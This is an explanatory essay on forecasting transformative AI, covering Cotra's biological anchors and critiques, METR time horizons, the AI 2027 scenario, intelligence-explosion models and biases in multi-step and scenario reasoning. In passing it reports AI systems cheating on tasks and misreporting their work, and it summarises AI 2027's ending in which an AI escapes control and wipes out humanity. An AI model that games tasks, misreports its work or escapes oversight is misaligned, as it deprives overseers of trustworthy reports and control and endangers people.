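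### From computation to a date

Cotra then asks when somebody could pay for this much computation. Epoch AI summarises her projections of three trends:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, and levels off once it has fallen by a factor of a million.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP.

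Judging by AlphaStar's cost, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At that price, the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost $300,000 trillion, thousands of times the world's annual output. Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. The table also assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every 2.5 years and that the American economy grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020.

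| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Gain from algorithms | Equivalent FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 times | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10^18 | 64 times | 1.3 × 10^31 |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 256 times | 1.2 × 10^33 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1,024 times | 4.6 × 10^34 |

The last column passes 3 × 10^34 in about 2044. Cotra used a wide range for the requirement instead of a single value, so 2044 only illustrates the method. Even huge errors in the requirement have a limited effect on the date, because the last column grows tenfold in about two and a half years while all three trends continue, and in about four years once spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s.

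With all the anchors combined, Cotra's model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

The 2100 figure is below 100% partly because Cotra gives 10% to "none of these" and assumes that in this case transformative AI doesn't arrive this century. The other 12 percentage points come from cases in which one of the anchors is right but training is still too expensive in 2100. With the same 3% growth, 1% of American GDP would by then be about $2.2 trillion, which would buy roughly 2 × 10^35 FLOP at the lowest price Cotra allows. That covers the medium-horizon median without better algorithms, but algorithms would have to become about 450 times as efficient to reach the long-horizon median and about 450,000 times as efficient to reach the evolution median.

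The result is fairly sensitive to the 10% weight on "none of these". The six anchors share the other 90%, and if one of them is right, the model gives an 87% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Raising the weight on "none of these" to 25%, which Cotra considers defensible, lowers the overall chance from about 78% to 65%.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejects this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs is almost no help in estimating the amount a computer would need. He considers the approach as unsound as forecasting AGI for the year in which computers use about 20 watts because a brain does.

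He also criticizes the assumption that better algorithms simply halve the computation needed every few years. *Bio Anchors*, a repost of Scott Alexander's review of the dispute, includes one of his examples, AlphaGo, the program that beat top Go players in 2016. By Cotra's rule, researchers in 2006 could have matched it with 8 to 16 times as much computing power. But they were only starting to learn how to train deep neural networks then, and 16 times the computing power seems unlikely to have made up for that.

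AI forecasts based on biology also have a poor record. Cotra told Filan that writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil had expected AGI between 2010 and 2030, when a computer as powerful as the brain would be cheap. She thinks they went wrong by leaving out the search for a program to run on it, and her anchors are meant to estimate what that search would require. Yudkowsky sees the earlier failures as a reason to distrust her forecast too.

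In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees that transformative AI will almost certainly not come from one giant run of trial and error, and that computing power is probably not the only obstacle. But he argues that the model shows which dates would be surprising. It projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford almost the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing. They will also have had forty years to solve the other problems, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

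His 50% estimate for 2060 is lower than the 60% to 65% he normally attaches to mild surprise, because he thinks such an extraordinary claim carries a burden of proof. He could sympathise with estimates from 25% to 75% for 2060, and from a third to about 90% for 2100.

His defence supports using the model to estimate a latest date more than an earliest one. If brute force would eventually succeed, the year in which it becomes affordable is a reasonable upper limit, even given Yudkowsky's Go example. But the example suggests that a new method could make the task possible long before the model's forecast date, so the model can't give a firm earliest date. Karnofsky notes that Cotra's report describes its forecasts as probably too aggressive for the next few years and too conservative beyond fifty years.

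### Cotra's revision and other people's inputs

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that the model's 2050 median had been close to her overall view in 2020. According to Hadshar, she then moved her own median to 2040. Her expected wait had fallen from 30 years to 18 in only two years. Some of her updates did not make the forecast earlier, such as her slightly lower confidence that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

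Cotra published conservative and aggressive inputs with her original model, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares the results. The conservative inputs give a 2% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2100, with a median of 2090. The aggressive inputs give 45% and 90%. Switching from conservative to aggressive inputs therefore multiplies the probability for 2036 by more than twenty, but the probability for 2100 by only 1.5.

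She had doubts about these inputs herself. She thought her hardware price forecasts were the estimates most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had not consulted the industry's own forecasts, and she trusted hers only for the years up to about 2040. She spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her data came from narrow tasks such as image recognition, where researchers could work directly on a clear benchmark, so she assumed slower progress for a transformative system.

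The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its participants about hardware prices, spending and training efficiency. As an independent check, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, keeping her anchors and weights. The model then gave a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100, which implies a median in the 2080s.

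This rerun probably puts transformative AI too late. By 2023, Epoch AI's data on prices and spending showed that some of the superforecasters' inputs were wrong, even though they made their estimates two years after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date. The result also conflicts with the 3.8% probability of transformative AI by 2070 that the superforecasters gave when asked directly. Anyone who accepts these inputs but gives such a low probability must reject the model's assumption that enough computing power would probably produce transformative AI.

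Other reruns gave earlier dates. Marius Hobbhahn, in *disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, assumed that a transformative model would need less computation relative to the brain and that algorithms would improve faster. His median was 2036, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 75% by 2052. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that updated the trends in such models and arrived at about 2030. Both estimates use the structure of Cotra's model, so they show how changing its inputs affects the date but do not independently confirm its anchors.

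*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, says that Cotra's report correctly predicted the AI boom but that its date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. It reports that current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates come mostly from people who expect today's methods to fail.

### Feedback from AI research

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on its own development until the transformative system exists. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model removes this simplification. As AI takes over more research tasks, algorithms and chips improve faster, which makes larger training runs affordable sooner and lets AI take over still more tasks. The forecaster chooses how easily AI can replace human researchers, how quickly hardware gets cheaper and how much training efficiency improves. The model then gives a range for the time between AI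 that slightly speeds up research and AI that can replace researchers completely.

Cotra's trends can show how strong this effect might be. Suppose the later of these two stages needs a thousand times as much computation as the earlier one, or about ten doublings. Before spending reaches its ceiling, her three trends provide about 1.3 doublings a year, 0.8 of them from hardware and algorithms and the rest from spending, so the gap takes 7.7 years to close. It takes 4.8 years if AI doubles the rate of progress in hardware and algorithms, and 2.2 years if AI makes that progress five times as fast.

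Sarma and colleagues report that the transition in Davidson's model takes a few years rather than decades under a wide range of assumptions. As with economic growth, bottlenecks such as building chip factories and running experiments could make the speed-up much smaller.

### The direct approach

Epoch AI's direct approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed in 2023, starts from scaling laws rather than comparisons with the human brain. Scaling laws describe the regular relationship between a language model's training compute and its errors in predicting text. Part of the error is unavoidable because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The rest measures how far the model's writing differs from human writing, and it shrinks as training compute grows.

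This excess error determines how much text a perfect judge must read to tell the two apart. If the excess is d per token (a token is a word or part of one), the evidence builds up by d with each token. Being 99% sure takes about 4.6 units, the natural logarithm of 99, so the judge needs about

k = 4.6 / d

tokens. With d = 0.001, this is 4,600 tokens, or several pages. If a model's scientific papers were indistinguishable from human ones over their whole length, it could presumably do the intellectual work of writing them. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the computation needed for this as an upper limit, since a useful AI scientist doesn't have to write exactly like a human.

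The compute required rises steeply with the length of the text. In the scaling laws of the time, ten times as much compute reduced the excess by roughly 30%. Making texts ten times as long requires a tenfold reduction, which takes about six and a half such steps, or three million times as much compute. The result depends heavily on the chosen length and on how much less perceptive a real judge is than a perfect one. Both are questions about AI and text, so the method avoids Yudkowsky's complaint about brains. However, it assumes that imitating the written products of research is enough to do research, and many scientific results depend on experiments that the text only reports.

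### Extrapolating the time horizon

Cotra had considered extrapolating AI's abilities directly, but told Filan that nobody agrees on what to measure. Someone who counts automated jobs could conclude that AGI is a thousand years away, while someone who thinks AI has already solved vision, movement and language could expect it in a few years. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since proposed measuring the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

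METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon for a higher success rate is much shorter. If b is 0.8, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours. Despite the similar name, this differs from Cotra's horizon length, which describes the trials used in training.

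In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later in the year, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

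Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours from there takes 3.8 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4.

| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4.2 months | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | early 2028 | early 2030 |

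Even the slowest of these trends reaches a working year within four years, but METR can no longer check whether the trend is continuing. In May 2026, it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it has too few long ones. Adding them is slow and expensive because somebody has to spend weeks on each one to establish how long it takes a person.

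The trend's meaning is also uncertain. Tasks with a clear goal and a score are easier to test than ordinary work, which involves vague instructions, colleagues and changing plans. No one knows how long a horizon AI would need to be transformative, either. A system that completes year-long software projects half the time might still be unable to run a laboratory.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, which followed its better-known scenario *AI 2027*, combines this trend with feedback like that in Davidson's model. It uses the time horizon to estimate when AI could do all the programming in an AI company, then models how automated programming and better research judgement speed up further progress. One of its later milestones is AI that at least matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

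The model also allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. This is plausible because someone who can manage a six-month project has most of the skills needed for a twelve-month one. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, the horizon grows from 12 hours to a working year in about 22 months, compared with 30 months at a constant rate. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. A small change in this assumption can therefore affect the forecast more than the choice between measured doubling times, and a few years of data can hardly distinguish a slightly accelerating trend from a steady one.

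### The far end of the century

Extrapolating the time horizon gives no independent information about 2100. Even if the horizon doubled only every 196 days, it would exceed 400,000 working years by 2040, far beyond any plausible threshold for transformative AI. A forecaster who puts 20% on dates after 2040 must therefore think either that the trend will stop or that long tasks are the wrong measure. That 20% is an assumption about how likely the method is to fail. The same is true of late dates in forecasts based on the direct approach. Its scaling law gives a finite amount of computation for a text of any length, and doubts about whether imitation is enough have to come from elsewhere.

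In Cotra's model, by contrast, less than half of the 22% probability left for dates after 2100 or never comes from the assumed chance that every anchor fails. With the superforecasters' inputs, the 22% rises to 40%, but that chance stays at 10%. The other 30 points depend on prices, spending and algorithms, which forecasters can gather evidence about. Davidson's takeoff model also takes the training requirement as an input. Once AI can help with research, feedback brings transformative AI sooner, but it does little in cases where AI never becomes useful enough to start the process.

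Adding the years from 2100 to 2126 makes little difference to Cotra's central forecast, which assumes that by then the price of computation has stopped falling and spending can rise only with GDP. At 3% growth, 26 more years would slightly more than double the affordable computation, a small change when the anchors differ by factors of thousands. With her conservative inputs, however, the probability rises from 50% in 2090 to 60% in 2100 and is probably still climbing, so a window ending in 2126 would give a noticeably higher figure.

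Cotra also left out the time that training would take. Filan pointed out that a computer performing 10^20 FLOP per second would take centuries to meet some of her estimated compute requirements. Cotra replied that developers can process much of the data in parallel, but she was unsure whether this would work for the evolution anchor or the longest horizons. Accounting for training time would push some of the probability assigned to later dates beyond 2100.

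The model's hazard rate falls from an average of about 2.8% a year between 2031 and 2052 to 1.7% a year from then until 2100. Spending on the largest training run can grow from $1 billion to hundreds of billions only once, and Cotra's projections place that increase before the mid-2040s. If transformative AI has not arrived when spending levels off, progress will depend on cheaper hardware, better algorithms and ideas whose timing cannot be predicted with any of these models.

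## Arguments from step-by-step scenarios

Scenario arguments can include events that trends in computing power leave out, such as a new research idea or a government's reaction to powerful AI. Some are stories with dates and characters, while others are lists of conditions with a probability for each.

### Automated research and a sudden acceleration

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI models to develop the next. OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster with Agent-1 than it would without AI, and three times as fast with Agent-2, which Chinese spies steal early in 2027. By March, Agent-3 programs better than the best human engineers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it but gets only a fourfold speed-up, because experiments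 still take time and computing power. In September, Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher, and its copies make about a year's progress every week. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China and loses control of its AI, which later wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down to build a safer system, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

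Alexander complains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers missed the supplements on computing power, timelines and takeoff, which he thinks turn the story into a serious research contribution. Without its characters, the story makes five claims:

- AI takes over most of the work of AI research.
- The extra research more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements.
- Limits on computing power, data and time do not stop the acceleration.
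- The resulting systems surpass people in most other fields as well.
- They change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes the most careful case for the first three claims. It defines an "intelligence explosion" as an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Tom Davidson is also an author, so the paper is not fully independent of his takeoff model.

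Their evidence that AI is taking over AI research comes largely from AI companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Neither figure measures how much faster the research went. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems still cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Even so, they cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

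The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that a later METR investigation inside Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work on AI. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the investigation most relevant to future progress.

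Whether the process feeds on itself depends on a number that Chan and colleagues call r, the returns to research effort. It can be understood with Jones's growth equation, in which technology A is proportional to all the research done so far, raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). That power is r. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that better software lets proportionally more AI researchers run on the same chips. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

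A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is 1.5, a thousandfold improvement in software makes progress ten times as fast. If r is 0.8, the same improvement slows progress to less than a fifth of its original rate, because good ideas become scarce faster than the number of researchers grows. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays the same.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial. The lowest estimate is also not far above 1.

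A shortage of computing power could still prevent the explosion. Researchers have to test their ideas, and if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available evidence suggests that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. Small experiments may be enough if researchers can extrapolate from them reliably, but nobody knows whether they can. Getting data is less of a problem in AI research, where a system can try a change and measure the result, than in biology, where feedback is slow and expensive.

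Training time is another limit, since the longest runs take three months or more. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) shows that the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes has a decisive effect on growth. If each AI generation brought twice as large an improvement factor as the last but always took three months to train, growth would be faster than exponential but would not become infinite in finite time. Ord concludes that truly runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

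The last two claims have much less support. Chan and colleagues accept that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. They also accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few companies without producing, for some years, transformative AI by Karnofsky's short definition.

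Leaders of AI companies have put dates on parts of this sequence. In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. A year later, Sam Altman said OpenAI was aiming for an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might fail completely. In 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in five to ten years. By August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), prominent developers thought machines had already begun to accelerate their own development.

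These dates are weak evidence about transformation. Amodei said what "could" happen, Altman named a target, and only Hassabis gave something like an ordinary forecast. All three statements concern capability, and all three men run companies that benefit when investors expect fast progress. Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher, has less commercial interest in such a forecast, although he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he expects automated research to bring much faster gains within a year or two. The METR investigation led several other forecasters to expect this sooner. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, gives full automation of AI research in 2027 slightly less than even odds, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's latest estimate.

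### Scenarios in which AI changes the world slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend the leading alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, building products, first using those products, and reorganising work around them. Fast progress in methods does not make the later stages equally fast, because firms must find out where a tool fails, retrain people and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades.

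One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They also examined a 2024 survey that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Because most used it only occasionally, AI helped with just 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. These figures predate AI systems that work alone for hours, so they are a poor guide to current use, but they show that counting users can greatly overstate AI's effect on work.

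Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology even though it changed almost every industry, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still be important. In a joint article later in 2025, they and several *AI 2027* authors agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. The two groups disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is likely in the near future.

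Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, doubts that today's methods can produce transformative AI. He argues that language models learn from descriptions of the world and lack what they need to predict the effects of their actions and plan. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes. That is about as much data as the text used to train the largest language models, yet the child understands everyday physics much better than they do.

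LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of making a mistake at each token, its chance of producing n tokens without one is (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, an answer of 500 tokens would be free of errors only 0.7% of the time. This would make long answers unreliable if a single mistake ruined them, but models can often notice and correct their errors. METR's time horizons, which grew from minutes to many hours, are hard to reconcile with the pessimistic version of this argument. The point about children learning from experience is stronger, especially for robots. LeCun is working on a different design and thinks machines will eventually surpass people, so if language models fall short, transformative AI would be delayed but not ruled out.

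In a third slow scenario, AI can improve itself but faces lasting bottlenecks. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander distinguishes bottlenecks that hold back AI itself, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that hold back its effect on the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. With both in place, AI gets slightly better, automates slightly more of the economy, including chip factories, and then improves again. He describes this as a gradual takeoff over decades.

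All these slow scenarios leave plenty of time for transformation within a century. If AI takes fifty years to reorganise the economy, it will finish well before 2126. A scenario that makes transformative AI unlikely over the whole period needs a lasting obstacle: a permanent ban, a collapse of civilisation, or something essential to intelligence that no research programme can reproduce. Forecasters have worked out such scenarios in much less detail than the fast ones.

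### Ten steps and a probability of 0.4%

The best-known attempt to estimate a probability from a scenario is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who had done well in several forecasting competitions, worked at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%.

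Their target requires that by 2043 AI does nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for under $25 an hour, and that people have already deployed it on a huge scale. They list ten steps necessary to reach this target and give each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
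| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | no longer a constraint |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots on a large scale | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
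| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% | 98% |
| All steps | 0.4% | 41% |

The multiplication is correct. For 2043, the probabilities of the first five steps multiply to 1.06%, and those of the five steps about avoiding disruption multiply to 37.7%. The product of the two is 0.40%.

The cost step has the lowest probability, and it also depends on how much computation the human brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. By that standard, the computers of 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve at most 100-fold within 15 years, so software would have to provide the remaining factor of 1,000. On Cotra's estimate, today's hardware would already be roughly good enough.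 Setting the probability of this step to 100% raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 2.5%.

Their definition of AGI also lowers the result. The contest described AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require deployment at scale. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI does not require robots that can do most physical jobs. If cost, robots and mass production are no longer obstacles, the remaining seven steps give a probability of 9%. Changing the estimate of the brain and the definition of AGI therefore accounts for most of the difference between the paper's estimate and that of the most sceptical judge.

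The authors support the remaining steps with history. Of the 31 predictions they list for when self-driving cars would arrive, 27 had already proved too early by 2023, and the other four dates had not yet passed. They also point out that steam engines helped mine coal for more steam engines, and computers helped design better computers, without sudden jumps in growth, so they doubt that early AGI would accelerate its own development. Chan and colleagues also mention the feedback between better chips and better chip-design tools, but they think AI may be different because it can replace people in a growing share of the research that produces its successors.

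### Why multiplying many steps can give too low an answer

In a long chain of steps, small differences in the probability assigned to each step make a large difference to the final estimate. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, ten at 90% give 35%, and ten at 95% give 60%. Few people can say whether a step in the development of an unknown technology has an 80% or a 90% chance, yet using 90% instead of 80% for every step more than triples the estimate. The paper's result corresponds to an average of 58% per step.

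Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. One way to commit it is to judge each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to survive six stages with roughly a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is evidently stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

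The same effect can be very large for AGI. If there is a 30% chance that the problem is fairly easy, with each of ten steps 95% likely to succeed, and a 70% chance that it is hard, with each step 45% likely to succeed, then the average chance per step is 60%. Multiplying ten of these averages gives 0.6%. But in the easy case all ten steps succeed 60% of the time, so the real chance is about 30% × 60%, or 18%. After five successes, a forecaster who conditions properly will conclude that the problem is almost certainly easy and give the sixth step a 92% chance.

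Chains also leave out alternative routes. If any of several methods would be enough, a low chance for one of them matters little. For example, when three independent methods each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49%. People also introduce error by avoiding probabilities near 100%. If ten steps should each be assigned 98%, their product is 82%, but someone who assigns each step 90% gets 35%.

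Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the main objections themselves and admit that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that their steps are general enough to cover many routes, since any AGI would need algorithms, affordable computing and enough chips. They also say they conditioned each step on the earlier ones. For example, they expect far more chip factories in a world where cheap AGI exists than in the world as a whole. But they think approaching AGI would make war and regulation more likely, so conditioning lowers some of the probabilities.

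This defence works for the hardware steps, but it is less convincing for the disruptions. The authors assume that if AGI arrives by 2043, it will arrive near the end of the period, which leaves twenty years for wars or depressions to interfere. They tell readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower these risk estimates substantially. But if all the technical steps succeed, early success becomes more likely, so some of that reduction belongs in the main estimate. On pandemics, the authors also write that they find it hard to be nearly 100% confident, and this kind of reluctance makes estimates from long chains of steps too pessimistic.

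Their best reply is that the same ten steps give 41% by 2100, which shows that the method does not force a tiny answer. This forecast implies a hazard rate of about 0.9% a year from 2043 to 2100. If that rate continued, the chance by 2126 would be about 53%, so one of the most sceptical numerical arguments about the next two decades supports roughly even odds for the century.

### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

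Written scenarios tend to err in the other direction, by seeming more probable than they are. Each added detail makes a story less probable, because more things have to be true, but it can also make the story easier to imagine. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. 85% of them rated "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

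Another of their experiments is closer to technological forecasting. In July 1982, 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul were split into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made the combination seem more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, even though it was less probable.

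The error depends partly on how the question is worded. In a problem about heart attacks and age, 65% of participants made the error when they estimated percentages, but only 25% made it when they estimated how many people out of a hundred fitted each description. Thinking about numbers of cases makes it easier to see that one group contains the other.

A reader of *AI 2027* can make the same mistake by finding its whole sequence more believable than the plain claim that AI will automate AI research before 2030. A reader can just as easily make the opposite mistake and reject the plain claim because the theft of Agent-2 seems far-fetched, although the acceleration does not depend on the theft. The chance that the story will happen as written is practically zero, but we can infer almost nothing from this about the chance of an intelligence explosion.

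Breaking an event into its parts can also inflate people's estimates of its probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked 120 students what share of American deaths had various causes. Students who judged natural causes as a whole answered 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, listing the causes separately raised the total from 32% to 53%. People think of more cases when somebody lists the types for them.

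Experts are affected too. Tversky and Koehler cite earlier work in which car mechanics and laypeople estimated the likelihood of different reasons a car would not start. The average probability they gave to causes outside the battery, fuel system and engine rose from 22% to 44% when the researchers listed specific faults instead of that general category.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders unintentionally show how an estimate can depend on which scenarios are listed. To show that their 0.4% estimate is less extreme than it seems, they describe twenty futures without transformative AGI and two with it, which suggests a starting guess of 2 in 22, or 9%. They concede that listing twenty futures with transformative AGI and two without it would have suggested 91%. Their ten steps have a similar effect, since each one draws attention to another way to fail, whereas a list of ten separate routes to AGI would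 draw attention to ways to succeed.

Philip Tetlock tested whether scenarios improve expert forecasts. In exercises reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists gave probabilities for the political future of Canada and Japan and worked through detailed scenarios for different outcomes, such as Quebec leaving Canada. They tended to raise the probability of each outcome as they imagined it, until the probabilities of rival outcomes added up to well over 100%. Their forecasts generally became less accurate because they gave too much weight to dramatic changes that did not happen.

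The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one grand theory and who usually forecast better. Their openness made them take every scenario seriously. Planners who use scenarios about AI can guard against this by giving probabilities to all rival outcomes and making them add up to 100%. A vivid story then couldn't gain probability unless another lost it, though this would not show which outcome is most likely.

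### What a scenario shows without a probability

A good scenario can show that a path is coherent. Writing down the steps raises questions that are easy to overlook, such as where AI would get the computing power to speed up research, or who would enforce regulation meant to stop it. It also reveals steps that contradict each other and steps that depend on a fact nobody has measured. For the intelligence explosion, those facts are the value of r and the amount of computing power that useful experiments need.

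A coherent step-by-step scenario is useful even if nobody can say how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the scenarios used by defence planners, who prepare for plausible and very damaging attacks without first agreeing on their probability. But coherence is a low standard, because rival scenarios can all be coherent and at most one of them will describe what happens.

Early signs can help to tell them apart. The fast and slow scenarios predict different things well before either reaches its end.

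| What to observe | Research that accelerates itself | Lasting bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Keeps rising as AI does more of the work | Rises for a while, then levels off |
| Adding more AI researchers | Speeds up progress even with the same computing power for experiments | Makes little difference without more experiments |
| Time between generations | Shrinks, or matters less because companies keep improving existing models | Stays at several months |
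| Work outside AI companies | Changes rapidly soon after the capability appears | Changes over decades |

The more likely a sign is under one scenario than under the other, the more informative it is. Suppose someone gives the fast path a 30% chance and expects a certain sign 60% of the time if that path is correct, but only 20% of the time if it isn't. Seeing the sign triples the odds of the fast path and raises its probability from 30% to 56%. A sign that is equally likely under both scenarios should not change the probability.

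Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI late should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second threshold needs a precise definition, since "automates" can mean anything from writing code to choosing what to study. For example, Anthropic's 26% figure covers work that AI completed under high-level supervision, while its 80% figure covers lines of approved code.

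Some of the most useful signs are hard for outsiders to see, so a company could automate most of its research before anyone else knew. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. The spending data would help to estimate r. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, also proposes placing auditors inside the companies.

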